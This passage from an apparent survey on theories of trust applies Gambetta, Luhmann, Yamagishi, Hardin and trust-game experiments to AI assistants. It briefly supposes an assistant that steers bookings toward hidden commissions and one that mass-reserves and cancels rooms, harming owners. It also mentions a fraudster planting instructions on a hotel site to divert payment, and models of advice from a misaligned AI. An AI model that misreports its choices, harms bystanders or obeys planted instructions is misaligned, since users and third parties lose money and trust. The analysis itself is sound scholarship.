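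Gambetta's scale runs from 0 for complete distrust to 1 for complete trust, with uncertainty in the middle. The point at which trust begins depends on what is at stake. The traveler to Lisbon might let a stranger at the airport watch her suitcase even if she thinks there is a one-in-fifty chance he will steal it, but she would not leave him her passport at the same odds.

Gambetta's phrase "not detrimental" differs from "non-hostile", the word that reached AI research through short lists of definitions. Hostility is an attitude, or conduct that shows it, whereas detriment is harm to the trustor, whether or not anyone intended it. If a clumsy friend offers to carry the trustor's laptop and she expects him to drop it, she doesn't trust him with it in Gambetta's sense, even though he isn't hostile.

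This kind of trust requires little else. The trustee does not need to have goodwill, make a commitment or serve the trustor's interest. Members of a criminal gang who count on one another's silence trust one another, even though everyone else might be better off without that trust.

The wording also doesn't specify what "detrimental" is measured against. The traveler overpaid for the commission hotel, so she is worse off than she could have been. But she might have paid even more if she had booked in a hurry by herself, and compared with that outcome, the assistant did her no harm. By the same standard, an adviser could keep most of every gain he made for his clients without acting to their detriment.

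*Trust and Political Agency* (Dunn, 2000) describes trust as both a passion and a policy for handling other people's freedom. On this view, trust matters because people are free not to do what we trust them to do. We don't need to trust a prisoner to stay in a locked cell, because the prisoner can't leave.

### Acting without checking everything

Luhmann was more interested in what trust is for. He thought that the future holds far more possibilities than anyone can examine, and that trust lets a person act as though some of them did not exist. Distrust can serve the same purpose, so Luhmann calls it a functional equivalent of trust in *Trust and Power* (1979). Someone who assumes the worst also has fewer possibilities to consider and can decide what to do next, though distrust is usually more burdensome. If the traveler distrusts her assistant, she may spend the evening on the phone to the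 one agency she has always used. She gets to Lisbon, but she now depends on a single source of information and never finds out whether the assistant would have managed.

Luhmann's later essay *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (2000), first published in Gambetta's collection, separates trust from confidence. People are confident that politicians will try to avoid war and that cars won't leave the road and hit them while they are out walking. They rarely think about these dangers, partly because they could do little about them. Trust requires a choice. A buyer can decline a used car, and parents can stay home instead of leaving a babysitter alone in the apartment, if they are willing to give up the car or the evening out. People blame something outside themselves when their confidence turns out to be misplaced, but they may regret their own decision to trust.

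Unlike Gambetta, Luhmann requires that the possible loss be greater than the benefit. Otherwise, he thinks, the decision is ordinary calculation. The traveler is trusting her assistant because she could gain a free evening but miss her sister's wedding. If she asks it which film to watch, she isn't trusting it in this sense, even if she is sure she will like the film.

The boundary between trust and confidence depends on how people see their situation. A patient can regard a visit to the doctor as a risky choice or as something the medical system makes unavoidable. Luhmann suggests that elections also move the boundary by turning some political confidence into trust, at least for voters whose party wins.

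### A definition meant for every discipline

*Not So Different After All* (Rousseau, Sitkin and colleagues, 1998) looks for common ground among psychologists, sociologists, economists and management scholars. It defines trust as a psychological state in which a person intends to accept vulnerability because of "positive expectations of the intentions or behavior of another". It identifies perceived risk and interdependence as conditions for trust across these disciplines. The paper distinguishes trust from behaviors, such as cooperating, and from choices, such as taking a risk, though trust can cause or result from either.

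This definition works across disciplines because of the word "or". Someone who expects good intentions, such as a devoted friend, can meet it, and so can someone who expects good behavior but has no opinion about intentions, such as a wary business partner. The word "positive" is similarly broad, because it could mean helpful or merely harmless. A philosopher who follows Baier and an economist could both accept the definition and still disagree about almost every case in which the trusted party behaves well for selfish reasons.

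### Strangers, institutions and experts

Generalized trust is the expectation that strangers will behave decently. Schilke, Reimann and Cook, in *Trust in Social Relations*, distinguish it from particularized trust, which concerns specific people, and categorical trust, which concerns members of a group. An article in The Hedgehog Review (2001) treats strangers as the central case, arguing that people need trust precisely when they cannot predict what others will do, because no system of sanctions applies and they have too little in common to guess.

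This conflicts less than it seems to with Gambetta's view that trust is itself a prediction. The traveler knows nothing about the particular man beside her at the airport, but she has a rough idea of how often people at airports steal suitcases. Someone from a place where nobody owned anything would have no such idea, so their trust would fit the article's description better than Gambetta's.

Luhmann argues that taking part in institutions such as the economy or the legal system requires confidence rather than trust, because people can't opt out. They can only "feel unhappy and complain". People who lack confidence become alienated, while people who lack trust withdraw from particular activities, as when rich Brazilians put their money into unneeded apartment buildings instead of industry. Luhmann also observes that people can think badly of big companies in general but be happy with their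 own bank.

Anthony Giddens, in *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990), calls arrangements of technical and professional knowledge "expert systems", a term computer scientists use differently, for an early kind of rule-based program. Someone who climbs the stairs at home relies on architects and builders he has never met, using knowledge he doesn't have. Giddens counts this as trust even though the person may never have decided to rely on them, so he does not accept Luhmann's distinction between trust and confidence. He thinks trust in people involves faith in their honesty or love, while trust in systems involves faith that the principles behind them are correct.

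Giddens also describes "access points", where the public meets a representative of an expert system, such as a dentist or an airliner's cabin crew. A calm flight attendant reassures nervous passengers about an industry they cannot inspect. An AI assistant's chat window similarly reassures users about the engineers, data and computers behind it. The flight attendant is on the plane, so her calm is some evidence that it is safe. An assistant's calm tone is much weaker evidence, since the assistant loses nothing if the booking fails.

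### Good conduct that sanctions secure

The psychologist Toshio Yamagishi thought that much of what people call trust is assurance, an expectation of good conduct based on the other person's incentives. In work with Midori Yamagishi published in 1994, he distinguished this from trust, which is an expectation based on the other person's goodwill. He illustrated assurance with an imaginary machine, taken from a Japanese children's promise, that would make a person swallow a thousand needles if he ever lied. Anyone who knew about the machine would believe him without learning whether he was an honest person.

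Hardin (2004) describes how a very small, close society punishes people who take the benefits of cooperation without contributing. People then have both moral and self-interested reasons to cooperate, and an observer cannot easily tell which motivates them. In a larger society, where most people are strangers, he expects that some regulation will be necessary.

Yamagishi used the distinction to explain why Americans in a survey expressed more trust in people in general than Japanese respondents did, even though Japan had a reputation as a society built on trust. He argued that stable relationships in Japan gave people assurance, so they had less need to form a view of outsiders. In his chapter of *Trust in Society*, he treats trust as a kind of social intelligence that helps people judge the risk of dealing with strangers who might offer new opportunities. On this view, trusting people aren't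 necessarily gullible, because they may have had more practice at judging strangers.

Assurance can also crowd out trust. In *Three Ironies in Trust*, Hawthorn argues that the conditions that sustain trust across a society may look like ones that leave no room for it. *Trust under bounded rationality* reports a similar paradox from James (2002), that changing the rewards so that everybody gains by cooperating removes the need for trust.

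Much work on making AI safe provides assurance in Yamagishi's sense. If the traveler's bank refuses any charge above 900 euros, she can be sure that the assistant won't spend more, whatever its character. A fine for hidden commissions would also give her assurance, but about the vendor, since the assistant has no money to lose. For most purposes, this is an excellent reason to rely on the product. But she learns very little from a year of bookings under a spending limit about what the assistant would do without one, just as people in a close-knit village learn little about strangers.

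### Four kinds of trustee

Suppose the traveler's flight is late and she reaches her guesthouse at midnight. A supportive owner has waited up and made soup because he was worried about her. A cooperative owner has waited up because late check-in was part of the deal. An indifferent owner went to bed at ten, as he always does, and may or may not have left a key out for her. A hostile owner has sold her room to someone else and plans to keep her deposit.

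None of the writers discussed here uses this list, so placing their views on it takes some interpretation. The table shows whether expecting each kind of conduct could count as trust.

| Account | Supportive | Cooperative | Indifferent | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambetta | Yes | Yes | Yes, if harm is unlikely enough | Only if the hostile party is unlikely to do harm |
| Luhmann | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the trustor chose to take the risk | No, expecting harm is distrust |
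| Rousseau and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Only if harmless conduct counts as "positive" | No |
| Giddens | Yes | Yes | Yes for systems, doubtful for people | No |
| Yamagishi | Yes | Only if goodwill explains it | No | No |

Yamagishi's view of trust is closer to that of Baier, a philosopher, than to that of Gambetta, a fellow social scientist. Yamagishi and Gambetta disagree most about whether we can trust someone who is indifferent to us. If the indifferent owner leaves the key under the mat on 99 nights out of 100, Gambetta has no reason to deny that a guest can trust the owner to do it, but on Yamagishi's account the guest has at most a good prediction.

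### Harm from a system that means no harm

Indifference is also the most important case for AI. If critics such as Ryan are right that AI systems have no feelings, then no AI system is hostile, and even a dangerous one passes a test of non-hostility. The short definition therefore cannot distinguish a safe system from a dangerous one if it is read as a claim about attitudes. Gambetta's wording can, because it is about how likely the system is to leave someone worse off.

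An AI system can cause harm by making a mistake, as when the assistant books the wrong Saturday. It can also cause harm by giving no weight to someone's interests while doing exactly what its user wants. Suppose the assistant reserves rooms at ten guesthouses to keep the traveler's options open, then cancels nine of them an hour before the free-cancellation deadline. She gets her first choice at no extra cost, but nine owners have turned away other guests and have empty rooms for the weekend. The assistant bore them no ill will and served its user's interest very well, so it did nothing wrong under the best-interest definition. Even so, the owners would be unwise to expect "not detrimental" conduct from it next time.

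The nine owners never chose to use the assistant. Many people are in this position, and Luhmann's distinction between trust and confidence helps to describe it. A passenger who orders a self-driving taxi trusts it, because she takes a risk she could have avoided. A pedestrian on the same street has only confidence, as he did when people drove all the cars. If the taxi crashes, the passenger may regret ordering it, but the pedestrian has no decision to regret. Someone applying for a loan in a town where every bank uses the same scoring software is more like the pedestrian.

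Recent research on AI partly allows for this difference. The 2026 study of public trust in generative AI in China uses a working definition close to generalized trust, but it covers only users, not people affected by others' use. Employees who have to use an AI system may have no trust, in Luhmann's sense, to withdraw, so a company that counted only how many staff used the software would miss their unhappiness. Wacquez and colleagues recommend a broad, unreflective notion of trust for robots, which resembles Luhmann's confidence more than his trust and has the advantage of applying to the pedestrian.

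Generalized trust fits AI less well, because people deal with many different strangers but often use the same AI model. Suppose 1,000 travelers each rely on a different stranger, and one stranger in 100 would cheat. On average, ten travelers lose their money, and the other 990 learn that people are mostly decent. Now suppose all 1,000 use the same assistant, which has a 1 percent chance of having a hidden flaw that costs every user money. The average loss is the same, but almost certainly either everyone loses money or no one does. Years of good experience with strangers provide evidence from many separate people, whereas a thousand happy users of one assistant might all be exposed to the same undiscovered flaw.

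People can also use a system that isn't hostile to harm its user. A fraudster might plant instructions on a hotel's website that lead the assistant to pay him instead of the hotel. An assistant without ill will could still be fooled this way, so the traveler would also need to know how well it resists manipulation by other people.

### Is this only a favorable estimate of risk?

Critics say the account doesn't distinguish trust from a favorable estimate of risk. An engineer who thinks a bridge has a one-in-a-million chance of collapsing has made such an estimate, and it is hard to see what calling it "trust" adds. The economist Oliver Williamson made a similar complaint in 1993. According to *Trust under bounded rationality*, we need a separate concept of trust because people can't work out everything that might happen. If they could reason without limits, Williamson would have been right,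 since trust would be just another name for risk.

Bauer defends the probability view against the charge that it makes people too calculating. A subjective probability describes how strongly someone expects something, and the expectation can be biased or wrong. He also limits trust to behavior the trustor prefers, so expecting a thief to steal isn't trusting him to do it. Neither point separates trusting people from betting on objects, and Bauer doesn't want to separate them, since he allows that someone can trust dice, cars and planes. Anyone who finds it odd to trust a die will count this against the probability view.

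Some evidence suggests that people do something other than estimate risk when they trust. Frederiksen interviewed people about trust for *Trust in the face of uncertainty* and concluded that trust and risk are different ways of perceiving others and managing uncertainty, rather than two parts of one decision. People worked to contain risks so that they could go on trusting, which he calls "risk compartmentalisation". This counts against the idea that people first calculate a probability and then trust if it is high enough. It is weaker evidence against an observer using probabilities to describe their trust, since people can behave as if they had made an estimate when they haven't.

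Defenders of the account can also accept the objection but deny that it matters, because social order only requires people to expect that others won't be hostile. *The Topology of Communities of Trust* quotes Thomas Hobbes on life without security, in which everyone is an enemy and there is no farming or navigation because nobody can count on enjoying the results. A farmer in that condition needs to be sure enough that his neighbors won't burn his field, even if they don't love him. Whether he calls this trust or a risk estimate doesn't affect his harvest.

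But Hobbes's solution was a ruler strong enough to punish people, which gives the farmer assurance in Yamagishi's sense. The argument shows that a society can function when people expect each other to do no harm, but not that trust consists only of this expectation. It works best for people in the pedestrian's position, who need self-driving taxis to hit very few people and someone with the power to take the taxis off the road if they hit more. It works less well for the traveler, who has given her assistant a credit card and some discretion. She can't estimate the chance that it will do her no harm without knowing what the harms might be, and it hasn't occurred to her that hotels pay commissions.

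## How does game theory define trust?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. The strategic account of trust, which grew out of game theory, defines trust as a move that leaves a player better off if the other side responds well and worse off if it doesn't. The other side's goodwill matters only if it changes what that side is likely to do.

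Suppose the traveler to Lisbon needs a ride back to the airport on Sunday, and a driver offers her a low price if she pays him now. She will never see him again, and nobody will hear about it if he cheats her. If she pays and he turns up, they each gain ten euros. If she pays and he doesn't come, she loses five euros and he gains fifteen, because he keeps her money and uses no gasoline. These payoffs come from a game by the economist David Kreps, which *Trust Games and Beyond* (Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, 2019) describes along with its many successors.

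| What happens | Trustor (traveler) | Trustee (driver) |
|---|---|---|
| She doesn't pay in advance | 0 | 0 |
| She pays and he turns up | 10 | 10 |
| She pays and he stays in bed | −5 | 15 |

Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, working from the last decision back to the first. The driver decides last. Once he has the money, he gets ten by turning up and fifteen by staying in bed, so if he cares only about money, he stays in bed. The traveler can work this out before she pays, so she keeps her money rather than lose five. Both gain nothing, although they could have gained ten each. A promise from the driver wouldn't help, because he would still get more by staying in bed.

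### When the bet is worth taking

The traveler is rarely sure that a driver is selfish. In *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems* (1982), the sociologist James Coleman argues that someone deciding whether to trust weighs the chance of winning, the amount to win and the amount to lose, just as a rational person does before placing a bet.

Let p be the probability that the trustee honors the trust, g the trustor's gain if he does and l her loss if he doesn't. Her expected gain is p × g and her expected loss is (1 − p) × l. Trusting him is worthwhile when the expected gain is larger, which is when p is greater than l/(g + l). With a gain of ten and a loss of five, the traveler should pay if she thinks the probability that the driver will turn up is more than one-third. If his absence would force her to take an expensive taxi and raise her loss to 20, the threshold doubles to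 20/(10 + 20), or two-thirds, even though the driver is no less honest than before.

Gambetta required only that the probability be "high enough" for us to consider cooperating, and Coleman's condition lets us calculate how high. The calculation applies to a trustor who neither likes nor dislikes risk for its own sake.

Coleman's main example is a banker at Hambros, a London merchant bank, who took a call from a Norwegian shipowner late one Friday. A shipyard in Amsterdam would not release the ship without £200,000 in cash, and a weekend's delay would cost the shipowner at least £20,000. Within minutes, and without a contract, the banker arranged for an Amsterdam bank to pay. He stood to lose £200,000 and to gain future business, which is harder to value. If he valued that business at £2,000, he needed to be more than 99 percent sure that the shipowner would repay him.

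Coleman thinks the probability is often the least known of the three quantities, and that this is why merchant bankers collect so much information about their clients. Good information makes the decision clearer by moving the estimated probability well above or below the threshold. But the trustor can also misjudge the loss, as the traveler did when she left hotel commissions out of l.

Coleman treats placing trust as an action that gives someone else control of resources, while Lee and See treat trust as an attitude that may or may not lead to action. On Coleman's view, someone who thinks the driver is 60 percent likely to turn up trusts him when she could lose five euros but not when she could lose 20, even though her opinion of him is the same.

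### When the two sides will meet again

Now suppose that the driver's customer lives in Lisbon and needs the same ride every Sunday. She pays him in advance each week until he fails to turn up, after which she never does so again. The driver chooses between a single gain of t, after which he gets nothing, and a smaller gain of r every week.

Money next week may be worth less to him than money today, and the customer could move away. Theorists therefore multiply his gain by a discount factor, δ, for each week he has to wait. A driver whose discount factor is 0.9 values ten euros next week as much as nine euros now. If he always turns up, his gains are worth r + δr + δ²r and so on, which adds up to r/(1 − δ). This is at least as much as t when δ is at least 1 − r/t. With r = 10 and t = 15, the threshold is one-third, so even a fairly impatient driver does better by turning up.

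The threshold rises with what the driver can gain by cheating. If the customer leaves a bag worth 200 euros in the car, the driver is better off returning it only if he values next week at least 95 percent as much as this week. Having arrived on time every Sunday for a year is therefore weak evidence that he would return the bag.

Repetition also stops working if both sides know which ride is the last. The driver has no reason to turn up for that one, so the customer won't pay for it. The driver then has nothing to lose by missing the ride before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier ride, back to the first Sunday. The folk theorem, a family of results in game theory, shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation if they can observe one another's past moves and the game has no known end. It doesn't guarantee cooperation, because two players who never trust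 each other also have no reason to change.

The customer notices at once when the driver isn't there, but a traveler may never notice that her assistant chose a hotel for its commission. Suppose the vendor makes ten euros on an honest booking and fifteen on a biased one, has a discount factor of 0.9, and loses the customer only if she finds out. By the same calculation, the vendor earns more by being honest if she would catch at least one biased booking in eighteen. Even occasional detection can therefore keep a vendor honest when it values the relationship, but the traveler won't catch any biased bookings if she doesn't know to look for them.

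### Reputation and rivals

Tourists take one ride each, so none of them can punish a driver by staying away next week. But if each tourist posts a review saying whether the driver turned up, and the next tourist reads it, the driver's rides again form a long sequence in which cheating today loses him business tomorrow. Andras and colleagues list reputation among the mechanisms that could support trust in AI systems with their own goals, but they warn that somebody has to decide which actions count against a system, and that reviewers may be fake.

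Coleman describes several kinds of intermediary between a trustor and a trustee. An adviser, such as a neighbor who vouches for a farmer, loses credibility if he is wrong. A guarantor loses money as well. The bank in Amsterdam knew little about the shipowner, but it trusted Hambros, which would have owed it £200,000 if he had defaulted. A website that recommends AI assistants is an adviser, while a card company that refunds a bad booking is a guarantor. The guarantor protects the traveler more and has a stronger reason to find out which assistants make mistakes.

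Partner choice works through competition. If customers can easily switch, a trustee who abuses one of them loses that customer's future business to a rival. Andras and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging rival AI systems from different producers. But switching only helps if the rivals behave differently. The traveler gains nothing by switching if every booking assistant takes the same hidden commission.

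A trustee can also try to repair the relationship after an error. Andras and colleagues report that, in theoretical models, an apology works only if it costs the system's producer something. A polite apology from an assistant costs almost nothing to generate, so on this view a refund is better evidence that the producer wants to keep the customer.

### What people did with real money

Reputation, contracts and punishment can all make a selfish person behave well, so an experiment on whether people trust without them has to remove all three. Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe did this in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (1995), using a game that economists now usually call the trust game. Both players started with ten dollars. The first could send any part of hers to the second, and the experimenters tripled whatever she sent. The second player then chose how much to send back. Each pair played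 once, and the procedure hid each player's decisions from the other players and from the experimenters.

Backward induction gives the same answer as in Kreps's game. A selfish second player returns nothing, so a selfish first player who expects this sends nothing. But EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, an online summary of the experiment, reports that 30 of the 32 first players sent something. The average amount sent was $5.16, and five players sent all $10.

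The second players were more divided. Of the 28 whose partners had sent more than a dollar, twelve returned a dollar or nothing, much as selfish players would be predicted to do. Another twelve returned more than their partners had sent. First players who sent five dollars got back $7.17 on average, and those who sent ten got back $10.20. Across all pairs, first players lost an average of about 50 cents by trusting.

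The result challenged the prediction that players would act selfishly, because the usual explanations for good behavior didn't apply. Berg and colleagues concluded that reciprocity is a basic element of human behavior and that people take it into account when they trust a stranger. The evidence is stronger for the first players than for the second, because many of the second players kept almost everything.

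In a second treatment, 28 new pairs read a summary of what the original 32 had done, including how many people had kept the money. The new first players sent $5.36 on average, slightly more than the original ones, and made an average profit of $1.10. The increase in the amount sent was not statistically significant, but the lack of a drop suggests that the original first players hadn't sent money out of naivety. The amounts that second players returned also followed the amounts sent more closely than before.

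### Trust, generosity or a taste for risk?

A first player might send money because she expects a return, or because she is generous and each dollar she gives up becomes three for a stranger. The economist James Cox separated the two motives by having some participants play a version in which the second player could not return anything. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi report that first players sent $3.63 on average in this version, compared with $5.97 in the ordinary game. Cox also gave some second players money that nobody had chosen to send. They passed on $2.06 on average, compared with $4.94 when a first player had trusted them. Expecting a return and wanting to repay trust both mattered, but much of what looked like trust or trustworthiness was generosity.

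Later studies disagree about which motive matters more. Ashraf and colleagues (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, point out that first players in many experiments lose money on average, so people who saw trusting only as an investment would keep making bad ones. In their own experiment, only 36 percent of those who sent anything expected a profit. Even so, what people expected to get back explained most of the variation in how much they sent.

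In *The determinants of trust*, Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024) found the reverse ordering among 7,236 people in Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, Britain and the United States. The best predictor of how much people sent was how much they gave away in a separate game where the recipient could only accept. Expected returns and tolerance for risk were weaker predictors. Even generosity predicted only 13 percent of the variation. Their sample is much larger, and it represents whole populations better than the students in most experiments do. But they measured expectations more crudely, asking people only what they would expect back after sending five units.

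People who like taking risks may also send money to someone they don't think is especially honest. Daniel Houser and colleagues found no systematic link between people's general attitude to risk and their behavior in the trust game, although it did predict their choices when a lottery with known odds replaced the second player. This suggests that people treat the risk of being let down by a person differently from other risks.

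Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser tested this idea. Their players each got 10 if the first player didn't trust the second, and 15 if the second player honored the first's trust. If the second player abused it, the first got 8 and the second got 22. By trusting, the first player could therefore gain 5 or lose 2, so by Coleman's condition she should trust if the chance of an honest partner was above two in seven, or about 29 percent. They asked each first player for the lowest chance she would accept. People demanded a higher chance when another person's choice decided the outcome than when a lottery with the same payoffs did. Bohnet and Zeckhauser called this difference betrayal aversion.

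In other experiments, by contrast, people were more willing to risk money on a person than on a lottery. Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning let people keep five dollars or risk it for ten, and told some of them that 46 percent of the possible partners were trustworthy. This gave trusting an expected value of $4.60, slightly less than keeping the money. Only 29 percent of people took the bet when it was a lottery, but 54 percent took it when it meant trusting a person. *Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?* describes two further studies, with 841 participants in total, that found the same preference and no sign of betrayal aversion. It tests the explanation that people feel uneasy about signaling distrust, even to someone they doubt.

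The two sets of experiments differ in ways that could matter. In Fetchenhauer and Dunning's game, a first player who refused to trust left her partner with nothing, while in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's the partner still got ten. Fetchenhauer and Dunning's participants also made a direct choice, while Bohnet and Zeckhauser's named a minimum probability, which doesn't require rejecting a particular person. In *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion*, Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020) offer a rival explanation: people respond differently to uncertainty about human behavior than to other uncertainty, whether or not betrayal is involved. *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?* (2025) compares human and machine trustees and concludes that both factors matter.

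Coleman's condition can fit any of these results with suitable payoffs. If the thought of betrayal is as bad for the traveler as losing another five euros, her loss rises from five to ten and the threshold from one-third to one-half. If she would feel ashamed of insulting the driver, refusing becomes less attractive and the threshold falls. This flexibility makes the condition useful for describing people's choices but hard to refute. Once the payoffs include betrayal, the theory also depends on the reaction that Baier used to distinguish trust from reliance.

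### Interests inside other interests

In Russell Hardin's theory of trust, which he calls encapsulated interest, I trust you if I expect you to take my interests seriously because you want our relationship to continue. Your interests then include mine. For example, the Sunday driver wants to keep his regular customer, so he has a reason to text her when a strike closes the airport, even though she never paid him to follow the news.

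Trust in this sense requires more than interests that happen to coincide. Two passengers on a bus both want it to arrive, but neither takes the other's interests into account. Trust also requires more than fear of punishment, since a driver who turns up only because the police are watching may have no wish to keep the customer.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Hardin's account describes only reliability. Its example is a sexist employer whose motive differs from the one in Potter's version. He wants to keep his relationships with the women who work for him going so that he can have sexual daydreams about them, and he therefore treats them reasonably well and takes account of most of their interests. He can ignore their interest in not being objectified because they don't know about the daydreams. He is trustworthy on Hardin's account, but the women would deny it if they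 knew why he employed them.

Hardin could reply that trust, as he himself argues, is limited to particular matters, so the women can trust the employer to pay them on time without trusting him to respect them. That answers part of the objection, but critics think the employer's motive undermines even their trust about pay. That trust would probably fail Baier's moral test as well.

Similarly, an AI vendor that wants to keep a subscriber has a reason to protect only those interests whose neglect might make her leave, and she won't leave over a commission she doesn't know about. Encapsulated interest is therefore a good guide to how a vendor will treat the parts of the service that customers can see.

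### Trusting as checking less often

In *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, Han, Perret and Powers (2020) model trust in an agent as continuing to cooperate with it while checking its behavior less often. Their model centers on the time that checking takes, such as the time a customer would spend checking every booking. They were interested in cases such as a virtual sales agent that recommends products from manufacturers with which the seller has a special relationship.

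The model is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, cooperating costs a player one unit and gives the other player two, so two cooperators make one unit each. Five strategies compete:

- Always cooperate.
- Always defect.
- Tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. A player has to check that move every round, which by default costs a quarter of a unit.
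- Trusting cooperation, which begins as tit-for-tat. Once the other player's cooperative moves outnumber the defections by three, the player keeps cooperating and checks only one round in four on average. If a check reveals a defection, the player returns to tit-for-tat.
- Trust-exploiting defection, which behaves well until it has reached the same threshold and then defects.

Two tit-for-tat players who cooperate for 50 rounds make 37.5 units each after deductions for their checks. Two trusting cooperators make about 46 each because they skip most of the checks. But a trusting cooperator who meets an exploiter loses a unit in each round before she catches him, which takes four rounds on average. If she checked only one round in twenty, catching him would take about eighteen rounds.

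Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 players who tend to imitate whoever is doing well, and measured how much of the time each strategy prevailed. Trusting cooperation was the most common strategy when checking reduced a player's payoff by up to about 0.3 units. Tit-for-tat did equally well when there was no deduction, but became much less common as the deduction grew. When the deduction was large, defectors prevailed. An intermediate amount of checking usually worked best, since players who checked too often wasted effort and players who checked too rarely attracted exploiters. When the deduction was small, careless trust reduced cooperation below the level that the other strategies would have reached without it.

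In interactions of about 20 rounds, trusting cooperation did best when the stakes were moderate. When Han and colleagues multiplied the payoffs by 1,000, exploiters dominated because one betrayal was worth more than the rounds that followed. Longer relationships made trust viable across a much wider range of stakes.

Han and colleagues expect people to use trust more with AI systems than with other people, because opaque systems are harder to check. This hypothesis follows from their model, and they did not test it on users. The model makes trust look riskier than it is by assuming that exploiters always know when a partner stops checking every round. But it also assumes that a check always reveals the truth, which makes trust look safer than it is, since the traveler's checks would miss the commissions.

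In this model, a player can trust to some degree while still monitoring, whereas many philosophers hold that monitoring can end trust. Nguyen's fully trusting climber, who has stopped questioning her rope, would be a player who never checks. She would do well only if nobody had learned to exploit her.

### Advice from an adviser who may be misaligned

The traveler often has to decide how far to follow a single piece of advice, with no later rounds in which to punish a bad adviser. *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) studies this problem for an AI adviser that may be misaligned. With a known probability, α, the adviser is aligned and honestly reports how likely it thinks each possibility is. Otherwise it can send any message. The user chooses the rule for responding to advice that gives her the best expected result if a misaligned adviser does its worst. Dworczak and Smolin use the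 worst case because the user can't rule out any behavior by a misaligned adviser. They don't assume that it is actually hostile.

Suppose the traveler is considering a flight with a short connection in Madrid. She thinks she has an even chance of making it, and the assistant knows whether she will. If the assistant is misaligned, the worst it can do is tell her the opposite of the truth. In that case, with α at 80 percent, a message that she will certainly make the connection is true 80 percent of the time, so she should treat her chance as 80 percent. If the assistant tells her that she will certainly miss it, she should treat her chance as 20 percent.

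Dworczak and Smolin prove that every optimal rule works essentially this way. The user has a "trust region", a set of reported beliefs that she takes at face value. She replaces any report outside it with the belief on its edge that minimizes her loss if the report was honest. When there are only two possibilities, the region is a range of probabilities that grows as α rises. Moderate reports are safe to believe because a misaligned adviser does more damage with extreme ones. A very confident AI system therefore has no more influence over the user than one that reports a belief at the edge of the region.

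Suppose making the connection would gain the traveler 10 euros compared with a direct flight, and missing it would cost her 20. Under Coleman's condition, she should book the connection only if her chance of making it is above two-thirds. With α at 80 percent, she should follow the assistant's advice to book. With α at 60 percent, she should take the direct flight whatever the assistant advises, because even its most confident advice leaves her chance below two-thirds.

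When a question has only two possible answers, advice is worthless in the worst case if α is one-half or less, because a misaligned adviser can lie just often enough to cancel out the honest reports. This is harder when there are more possible answers. Suppose the adviser knows which of ten hotels is best for the user, and each is equally likely to be the best. To make the advice useless, a misaligned adviser would have to ensure that she hears each name equally often, whichever hotel is best. It can't do this if α is above 10 percent, because an aligned adviser would already name the best hotel too often. Advice can therefore have some value even when the adviser is probably misaligned, provided that small improvements in the user's information improve her decision. If she has only a simple choice between accepting and rejecting, and no private information, she still can't benefit in the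 worst case when α is below one-half.

The hardest number to obtain is α, which Dworczak and Smolin take as given. The worst case is also a poor description of a vendor that takes commissions, since it wants to sell particular rooms rather than ruin the traveler's weekend. If the traveler knew which rooms those were, she could discount the assistant's praise of them and believe the rest.

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) consider a designer who lets an AI system of unknown alignment make risky decisions, such as which patients to treat. The designer can limit how many people the system treats and how much information it receives about them. They find that the best restrictions on information are lopsided. For example, the designer might let the system see data that help it predict who will benefit from a treatment, but restrict data that would help it predict whom the treatment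 would harm.

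## What happens when people and AI systems play trust games?

The strategic account defines trust by what a player does with the money, so experimenters can have a machine play either role in the trust game and compare the results with games between people. *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025), which draws on some thirty years of experiments, reports that human first players typically send about half of their money.

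### Sending money to a robot

In *Trust in Humans and Robots*, Schniter, Shields and Sznycer (2018) had 387 people, mostly undergraduates, play a version of Berg and colleagues' trust game for real money. Each first player received ten dollars. Of these players, 85 were paired with another participant, 71 with a "robot" that was only a computer program, and 73 with a robot whose earnings went to a participant who made no decisions.

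If a first player sent six dollars, for example, the program returned an amount picked at random from those that human second players had returned when sent six dollars. The experimenters explained this to everyone beforehand, so nobody had to guess how the program would behave.

People sent about the same amount to all three kinds of trustee. With groups of this size, the true difference between the amounts sent to the person and to the lone robot could still be about a dollar in either direction, but nothing suggests that people were reluctant to trust the robot. Afterward, they rated their feelings on a five-point scale. The last three columns of the table show how closely a first player's feelings were related to the money, where 1 means a perfect relationship and 0 means none.

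| Trustee | Average sent | Gratitude for money returned | Anger at money kept | Guilt about sending little |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | $6.01 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Robot that earns for a person | $6.18 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Robot alone | $6.11 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.00 |

Contentment and frustration, which don't depend on another party, followed the players' own earnings in all three groups. Players who faced the lone robot were about as angry on average (1.8 out of 5) as those who faced a person (1.7), but the two groups differed in how much their anger depended on the trustee's decision.

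Coleman treats placing trust as an action, so by his definition the three groups trusted equally. A philosopher who follows Baier would look at the anger and gratitude and conclude that the people who faced a robot had a weaker form of trust, or only relied on it. A larger sample would not settle the disagreement, because the two definitions count different things as trust.

The emotions people reported don't clearly support the moral account. Anger at the robots was weaker but still present, and it may have been aimed at the experimenters or at the stingy students whose choices the program copied. People also reported their feelings after they knew the result, and nobody measured the readiness to feel betrayed that, on Holton's account, is there from the start.

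The similar sums also have more than one possible explanation. Schniter and colleagues expected them partly because a robot that copies people gives the first player information about people, so she may have been betting indirectly on her fellow students. Or two effects may have canceled out. James Cox's experiments suggest that part of what people send is a gift, and since a lone robot can't enjoy a gift, people should send it less. But betrayal aversion, if it is real, should lead people to send a robot more. To separate these effects, the experimenters would have needed a version like Cox's, in which the robot couldn't return any money.

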